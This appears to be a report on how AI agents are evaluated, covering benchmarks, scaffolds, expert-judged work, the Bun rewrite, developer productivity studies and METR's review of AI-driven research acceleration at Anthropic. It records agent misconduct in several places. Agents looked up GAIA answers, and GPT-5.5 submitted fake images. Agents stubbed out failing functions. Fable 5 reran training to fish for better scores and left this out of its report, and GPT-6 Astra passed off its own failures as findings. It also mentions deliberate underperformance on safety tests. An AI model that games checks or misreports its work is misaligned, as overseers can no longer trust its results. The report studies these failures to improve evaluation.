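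The individual metrics are more informative than the total. They show that agents which can do a task still often fail at it, and that they give poor warning when they have failed. Better accuracy will reduce both problems, but Rabanser and colleagues think the problems would still matter in unsupervised, high-stakes work until success rates reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They note that extending the recent trend in a straight line would bring reliability to 100% in three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

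The study ends with models from May 2026, so it doesn't show whether late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra have closed the gap. The gap matters less when someone checks the work. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestions, but an unchecked agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of refunds will pay some customers the wrong amount.

### Changing the scaffold

The Princeton group also runs the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compares models, scaffolds and costs. For the original paper, the group did 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each.

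An older example shows how much a scaffold can matter. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. With this scaffold, the model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The best scaffolds typically used more computing power per task and had prompts written for the benchmark, with separate stages for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The gap therefore combines several changes, some of which might not help with other kinds of work.

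The leaderboard's results on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, separate the model from the scaffold more cleanly. Costs are for all 45 tasks:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% for $332 | 77.8% for $87 |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% for $412 | 42.2% for $169 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 35.6% for $375 | 33.3% for $127 |

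These figures come from Princeton University's *Claude Code* page and its pages for *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

Opus 4.5 appears slightly worse than Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but solves 16 more tasks with Claude Code. Neither scaffold was best for both models, so running every model in the same scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The four-task difference between the scaffolds for Opus 4.1 could be due to luck, but the 16-task difference for Opus 4.5 is unlikely to be. After correcting a few scoring errors by hand, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team declared CORE-Bench solved. Anyone who had seen only the 42.2% would have expected the benchmark to remain unsolved for much longer.

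In an automated analysis of 2,184 transcripts from the leaderboard, Kirgis (2025) found that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. Adding a checking tool to a scaffold might therefore improve results, but tasks with checkable solutions may also be easier, so the gain could be smaller than this difference suggests.

### Changing the effort and the budget

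Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. A higher setting costs more and doesn't always help. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 gained nothing from the high setting with either CORE-Agent or the generalist scaffold, as Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* page shows. According to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* page, the high setting lowered Opus 4.1's score with CORE-Agent from 51.1% to 42.2% and raised the cost from $412 to $510. On AssistantBench, it raised the model's score from 7.3% to 13.8% and about doubled the cost. Repeated runs would show which of these differences are due to more than chance.

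Token limits are also hard to compare across models. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4.7 can use up to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for the same text, so the same limit could cover up to 26% less text. Opus 4.7 also reasons more at higher effort settings, especially late in a run, so a limit that was more than enough for Opus 4.6 might stop Opus 4.7 before it finishes.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its results. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* comparison varies the model and its provider but keeps the tasks, simulated customer, step limit and scoring the same. The highest score on November 20, 2026 was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1. OpenRouter chose the test to detect differences between providers, so it is not a good guide to which model is most capable.

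### What a weak set-up can show

A low score from a weak set-up gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The 33% result showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could fix at least that share of the bugs, but not that it couldn't fix the rest. This matters most for safety tests. A company that wants to show that a model can't carry out a cyberattack has to try hard to help the model succeed, because attackers may build better scaffolds after the release. If more tokens, more attempts and better tools no longer raise the score, there is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, though someone could still find an approach that the evaluators missed. The model may also have deliberately performed worse than it can.

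Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Rabanser and colleagues found that the scaffold they used for GAIA gave agents access to a folder containing the answers, and that agents had also looked up answers on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. The scaffold also lacked a piece of software, which made agents fail every task with an Excel file. The researchers fixed these faults for the final version of the study. According to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the leaderboard had dropped another scaffold in December 2025 because its worked examples included tasks from the test.

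### Accuracy and cost

Evaluators can often raise an agent's score by paying for more attempts or longer reasoning. Suppose agent A succeeds half the time and costs $1 per attempt, while agent B succeeds 80% of the time and costs $5. If a program can check the results, A can try up to three times and stop when it succeeds. With independent attempts, it would succeed 87.5% of the time at an average cost of $1.75. If nobody can check the results, B's extra accuracy may be worth the money.

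A chart with cost on one axis and accuracy on the other shows such trade-offs. The best choices lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without being worse on the other. On GAIA, Opus 4.1 scored 28.5% for $1,307 in a scaffold called HF Open Deep Research. It scored 68.5% for $562 at high effort in the generalist scaffold. The first combination is off the frontier because it cost more than twice as much and scored less than half as high. Princeton University's *About HAL* page gives a harder case, an agent that is 1% more accurate but ten times as expensive. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the money may depend on whether the agent is used in a hospital or to sort a company's email.

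Costs in dollars can mislead because prices change. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 cost 59% less than Opus 4.1, but Anthropic charged a third as much per token for the newer model. At equal prices, its run would have cost about 23% more, so it used more tokens to solve fewer tasks. The leaderboard's costs also don't account for discounts on text that a provider has recently processed, which can make up much of an agent's prompt. Forecasters therefore need token counts to distinguish lower token prices from more efficient agents.

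### What a report of results should contain

In a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, Princeton University researchers wrote that benchmark evaluations still focus almost exclusively on accuracy. Readers who want to use a score for a forecast or a decision need more than that:

- **The system.** The exact model version, the provider, the effort setting and the temperature, along with the scaffold's version, prompts and tools.
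- **The limits.** The maximum tokens, time, steps and money per task, and how many runs reached each limit.
- **The attempts.** The number of successes and attempts on each task, from which readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k themselves. If the agent made several attempts and submitted the best, the report should explain how it chose.
- **The uncertainty.** An interval that takes account of the number of tasks. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 results, but if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, the repeats add nothing to what the 26 tasks show about new ones.
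- **The cost.** Tokens as well as dollars, with the prices and date.
- **The failures.** How the agent responded to reworded instructions and failing tools, which rules it broke, and whether its confidence gave any warning.
- **The checks.** Who read the transcripts, what faults and cheating they found, and how the score changes without the affected runs.

Evaluators running safety tests also need to report which scaffolds, prompts and budgets they tried during elicitation, how long they spent on them, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

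## Work judged by experts rather than by automatic checks

Most agent benchmarks use verifiable tasks, where a program can quickly check whether the agent succeeded. Much professional work consists of judgment tasks, where only knowledgeable people can assess the quality of the work or there is no fast, clear feedback. Since 2025, several groups have had experts judge agents' work roughly as they would judge a colleague's. Agents usually do worse by this standard than on automatic tests, but the gap varies enormously between studies.

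### Code that passes its tests

METR applied both kinds of scoring to the same code in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed the code by hand to judge whether a project could merge it (accept it into the main code) without further work. None of the code it reviewed met this standard, even when it passed the tests. The usual faults were missing tests for the new code, poor formatting and code that other people would struggle to maintain.

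The work could still be useful. METR estimated that code that had passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time, about a third of what the whole task would have taken without AI.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each agent's approval rate by 68%. An agent with a raw rate of 34% would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

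Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of edits.

Benchmark designers have started to score agents by this stricter standard. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Agents had scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified many months earlier, but the two benchmarks also have different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the stricter standard.

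### Paid professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) extended expert judging to 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an agent's version with a human's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

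Results on the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, look very different. Its projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July update, human reviewers compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

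| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Whole freelance projects in 23 fields, including 3D modeling, architecture, video and web applications |
| Tasks | 220 in the public set | 240 |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Standard | At least as good as one professional's version | Good enough for a paying client |
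| Score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The two standards are fairly similar, so the type of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval tasks come with the necessary files and require output that an agent can often produce with a few lines of code. The Remote Labor Index covers 72 file types, and an agent may have to operate professional design software for hours. 新智元 notes that longer projects on this benchmark are not reliably harder for AI, which is another reason not to apply METR's time horizon outside software.

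The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In the July round, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, both well behind Fable 5. Some of this progress came from the scaffold, which now included a second agent acting as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it passed or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

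US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. It would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI. The automatic reviewer ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, but it scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as people did and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. That would have put GPT-5.5 at nearly 19%, above the human reviewers' score for the much stronger Fable 5. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work. A reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape, so judging such work requires many of the same skills as doing it.

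Another dispute is over which jobs to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, and that many ordinary tasks are already not worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Their selection suits tracking the most advanced models, but forecasting job losses across the economy requires a selection closer to GDPval's.

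### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff, whose standards it knows from daily use. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

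Epoch AI scored the results on the criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 65%. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it.

The models may have met the easier criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing these jobs. The models suggested promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a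 report could have passed this work.

In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart too crowded to make its point clear, whereas a staff designer drew a clean, simple one. In general, models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

Epoch AI has since tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard. Leading that index therefore does not guarantee that a model can do even one small organization's work unsupervised.

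These results are good evidence about whether agents could replace staff at Epoch AI, but much weaker evidence about whether agents could help them. A draft that meets two thirds of the criteria may save an employee hours, or it may take longer to check than to redo. The agents also get only one attempt, so they receive none of the feedback that a manager would normally give a new employee.

### METR's judgment tasks

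METR has a narrower interest in whether AI could take over AI research. In its earlier *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, METR concluded that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Part of the evidence came from eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's systems and working out how to imitate sunlight.

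METR then added tests of judgment to its checks of new models. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, along with a set of conceptual arguments with quality ratings. METR (2026) used the arguments again to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. These tests were small. METR gave Opus 5.5 five tasks and had access to the model for ten business days.

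In November, Kinniment and colleagues presented results that included two judgment tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing evaluations is a good test because the judges do this work for a living and would benefit from a good design. The test is demanding, and many human proposals for new benchmarks would probably fail it too, so a model's result would be easier to interpret alongside a score for human designers who had the same information. The argument task is easy to score once people have rated the arguments, because a program can compare a model's ratings with theirs, but this assumes that the human ratings are right.

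METR has found clearer gains on work that a program can check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and a strong result in a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

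### Original research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests agents on a complete research project. Each agent had to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training that beat a strong existing method. It had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the agents' inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing that method.

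Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after similar amounts of wall-clock time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' own reports gave a much better impression of the work. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a higher score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Its final report mentioned them only briefly, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented existing ideas as new. The task had an automatic score, but Owen and Bye needed experts to work out how much of it came from a real invention.

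Newer models did better, though they apparently had the advantage of having been trained on text describing the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of that method, which it seems to have memorized. Fable 5.1 also tried the method but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 didn't match the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the original paper. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

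InnovationEval sets a high standard because it compares agents with a published success. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail and are never published. Without results from people given the same starting point and computing budget, the 15% figure can't show how far the agents were from a typical researcher. It also comes from a single invention, so another research problem might have produced a very different figure.

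Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects, so the agents could not have memorized the answers. The projects' original authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Such reviewers know the subject better than anyone else, though they may favor their own approach. The study shows that good engineering can end in unacceptable research, but two projects are too few to show how often this happens.

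### Why checkable work may improve faster

Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation for the divide. A model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Unit tests can score a million attempts at a coding problem cheaply. If an expert earning $100 an hour spent an hour on each attempt instead, the scoring would cost $100 million. Some choices also take a long time to judge, such as a research direction whose value may not be clear for months.

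Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of faster progress on three: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of math benchmarks. Models trained to reason before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely heavily on programming and math tasks, where a program can usually check the answer.

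The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its tasks are also scored by a program, so easy checking can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

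AI companies could use language models as judges to extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check. The Remote Labor Index shows the danger that training will reward an agent for producing fake images of a 3D model if the judge accepts them. Better judges would reduce this problem. Where people find it easier to recognize good work than to produce it, AI judges may eventually find it easier too.

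Agents can also fail these tests for reasons other than poor judgment. An agent may understand what a client wants but be unable to operate the design software. A clearer instruction or an automatic formatter could fix some of the faults METR found in its 2025 study, such as poor formatting. To distinguish such problems from bad decisions, reviewers would need to record why they rejected each piece of work.

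### Is judgment improving too?

Another interpretation is that agents are also improving at judgment tasks but started from a lower level. Remote Labor Index scores rose more than sixfold in about nine months, and GDPval scores rose from under half of comparisons to more than four fifths in about six months. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step of its work.

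Models have also improved on METR's evaluation-design task. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. The bar may measure general quality, and a design may have to be better still before METR's staff would want to use it.

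Pass-or-fail judgments can also hide progress for a long time. Suppose a project must meet all ten of a client's requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, about 1% of its projects would be acceptable. At 90% the figure would be 35%, and at 95% it would be 60%. The agent would seem useless during most of its improvement and then suddenly become useful. Real requirements are not independent, so the change should be more gradual, but low acceptance rates are still poor evidence that quality has stopped rising.

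A large gap in ability may represent a short delay. If the time horizon on verifiable tasks doubles every 3.6 months, a skill that lags by one year would have a horizon a tenth as long. Forecasters therefore need to know whether the delay is constant or growing. In METR's merge study, approval by maintainers rose more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This may mean the gap is growing, but METR considered the result only suggestive.

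Together, the studies suggest that models' judgment is probably improving, but they don't show whether it is keeping pace. Finding out would require the same judges to assess several generations of models on the same tasks and by the same standards. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

### Problems with human judges

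GDPval hid the source of each piece of work because people may score work higher or lower when they know an AI produced it. Removing names isn't always enough, since experienced judges may recognize an AI system's style, and impossible geometry in a 3D model reveals that an AI made it. Blinding is nearly impossible when researchers review an attempt at their own unpublished question.

Judges also disagree. Pairs of GDPval's experts gave the same verdict about 71% of the time, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their projects had accepted. Random disagreement pushes win rates in paired comparisons toward 50%. If a quarter of verdicts were coin tosses, an agent whose work was truly better 90% of the time would win only 80% of comparisons, and one whose work was better 20% of the time would win 27.5%.

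High agreement between judges can also mislead when almost all the work fails. Two judges who each accept a random 2.5% of projects will agree on about 95% of them. Evaluators should therefore report agreement on the projects that at least one judge accepted, or use a measure such as Cohen's kappa that allows for chance.

Most of the samples are small. An agent that fails all 11 of Epoch AI's tasks might still succeed on up to about 24% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. Testing six models on the same 11 tasks does little to narrow that range, because all six may fail for reasons peculiar to those tasks. The Remote Labor Index is more precise. Fable 5's score of 16.1% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck, although the larger budget may have contributed.

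Judges' standards can shift unintentionally. Clients may expect more from freelancers as AI tools spread, and maintainers who receive a lot of AI-written code may become stricter or more tired. Epoch AI dropped the chart task, which makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do but lowers the average. If the chart task had been kept as a twelfth task and given full marks, the leaders would have scored about 68% instead of 65%. To measure a trend, evaluators can keep a separate running total that includes such tasks and have current judges rescore some old work without knowing its date.

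If three experts each spent half an hour on each of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, reviewing a single agent would take 360 hours. Running automatic tests first would reduce the work, since nobody needs to review a program that doesn't start. But overly strict tests would reject good work before an expert saw it, so experts should also review a random sample of the rejected work.

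## Agents in use: large projects, developer studies and company records

Records from companies and open-source projects show what happens when people use agents for their own work and have to deal with the results. Some of these jobs are much larger than any benchmark task. The agent's contribution is harder to judge than in a benchmark, because people choose the jobs, step in when something goes wrong and often report only what worked.

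### The Bun rewrite

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. Bun's creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The old version had 535,496 lines of code. One engineer monitored the agents, and the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand.

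Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for translating Zig into Rust, then tested them on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another fixed them. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files. Sumner merged the new version after it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

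Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions, which nobody would have done in a benchmark run. Early on, the agents disrupted each other's work with version control commands. Later, when they had to make the code compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones.

The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all since fixed. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding 563 Rust file names inside the installed program.

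Three engineers working for a year would put in roughly 6,000 hours, while the best time horizons were about a working week. These figures are compatible because agents could do much of the work as many short tasks in parallel. They could do so because the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, the tests checked the result, and the files averaged only 370 lines. Cotra had also estimated much longer horizons for extremely well-specified projects.

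The port shows that such attempts can succeed, but not how often they do. During the port, Sumner wrote of "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", in a comment that Hacker News forum user legerdemain later quoted. If the code had been thrown out, far fewer people would have heard about the project. Ten published successes could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

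Sumner says that without the agents the team would never have attempted the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so the agents did not replace three engineers.

### A company that set out to double its output

Studies that include every developer at a company avoid the problem of hidden failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

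By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To estimate AI's share of this increase, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as developers used AI more.

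The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once. Better models or other changes at the company may have caused it. He and colleagues therefore put AI's total effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two alternative methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. Those methods attribute the shared increase to the time period rather than to AI, so they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

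The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output while light users' output did not increase, though this may be because the most productive developers found more uses for AI.

Reviewing all this code became a problem. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company responded mainly by automating reviews:

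| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about security flaws or hard-to-maintain code, which can take years to cause trouble.

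### From writing code to releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that take a task and work alone. The table shows their combined effect.

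| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing and planning. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and the later effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

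[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the share of a small gain that carries over to the next stage, and σ measures how easily more output from the earlier stage can replace later effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The estimate shows that human bottlenecks could produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that they did. Agents may also write more lines than a person would for the same feature, or developers may put more features into each release.

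More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where agents may be more valuable.

### METR's developer trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test directly whether AI saves time. It had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they save.

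METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In its February update on the trial (METR, 2026), METR called these results an unreliable signal and said the true speedup was probably larger.

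Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part in METR's study, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on most of a developer's work, but 80% on tasks that would take up 30% of the time without AI. The true saving is 31%, but if the developer holds back those tasks from the trial, it will show a saving of 10%. The real bias could be smaller, because developers held back tasks on which they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong.

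Agents also made task times harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. Each has a weakness. Fixed tasks, for example, stop developers from holding work back but take them away from the projects they know.

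### How closely people supervise agents

Little public data shows how long agents work before a person steps in. The Bun project's own log, one of the more detailed records, shows new commits in most hours of the night for 11 days, so the agents probably worked for hours at a time with nobody watching.

GitHub's public records show whether anyone reviewed the finished work, but they measure supervision only indirectly, because a developer may have watched the agent throughout. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source repositories, mostly from prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between contributors.

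The rate fell below 30% for people who run fleets of agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so part of the gap comes from who they are and what they work on.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI got no explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code had their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Less review could mean that people have learned when they can trust agents, or that they can't keep up. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers' growing workload suggests that failing to keep up was at least part of the cause.

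### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

For 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

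METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

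The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at the Mythos generation. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and the causes add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

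Readers can't check much of the reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

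In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report included details the public version left out. It put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

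### Where field data and benchmarks agree

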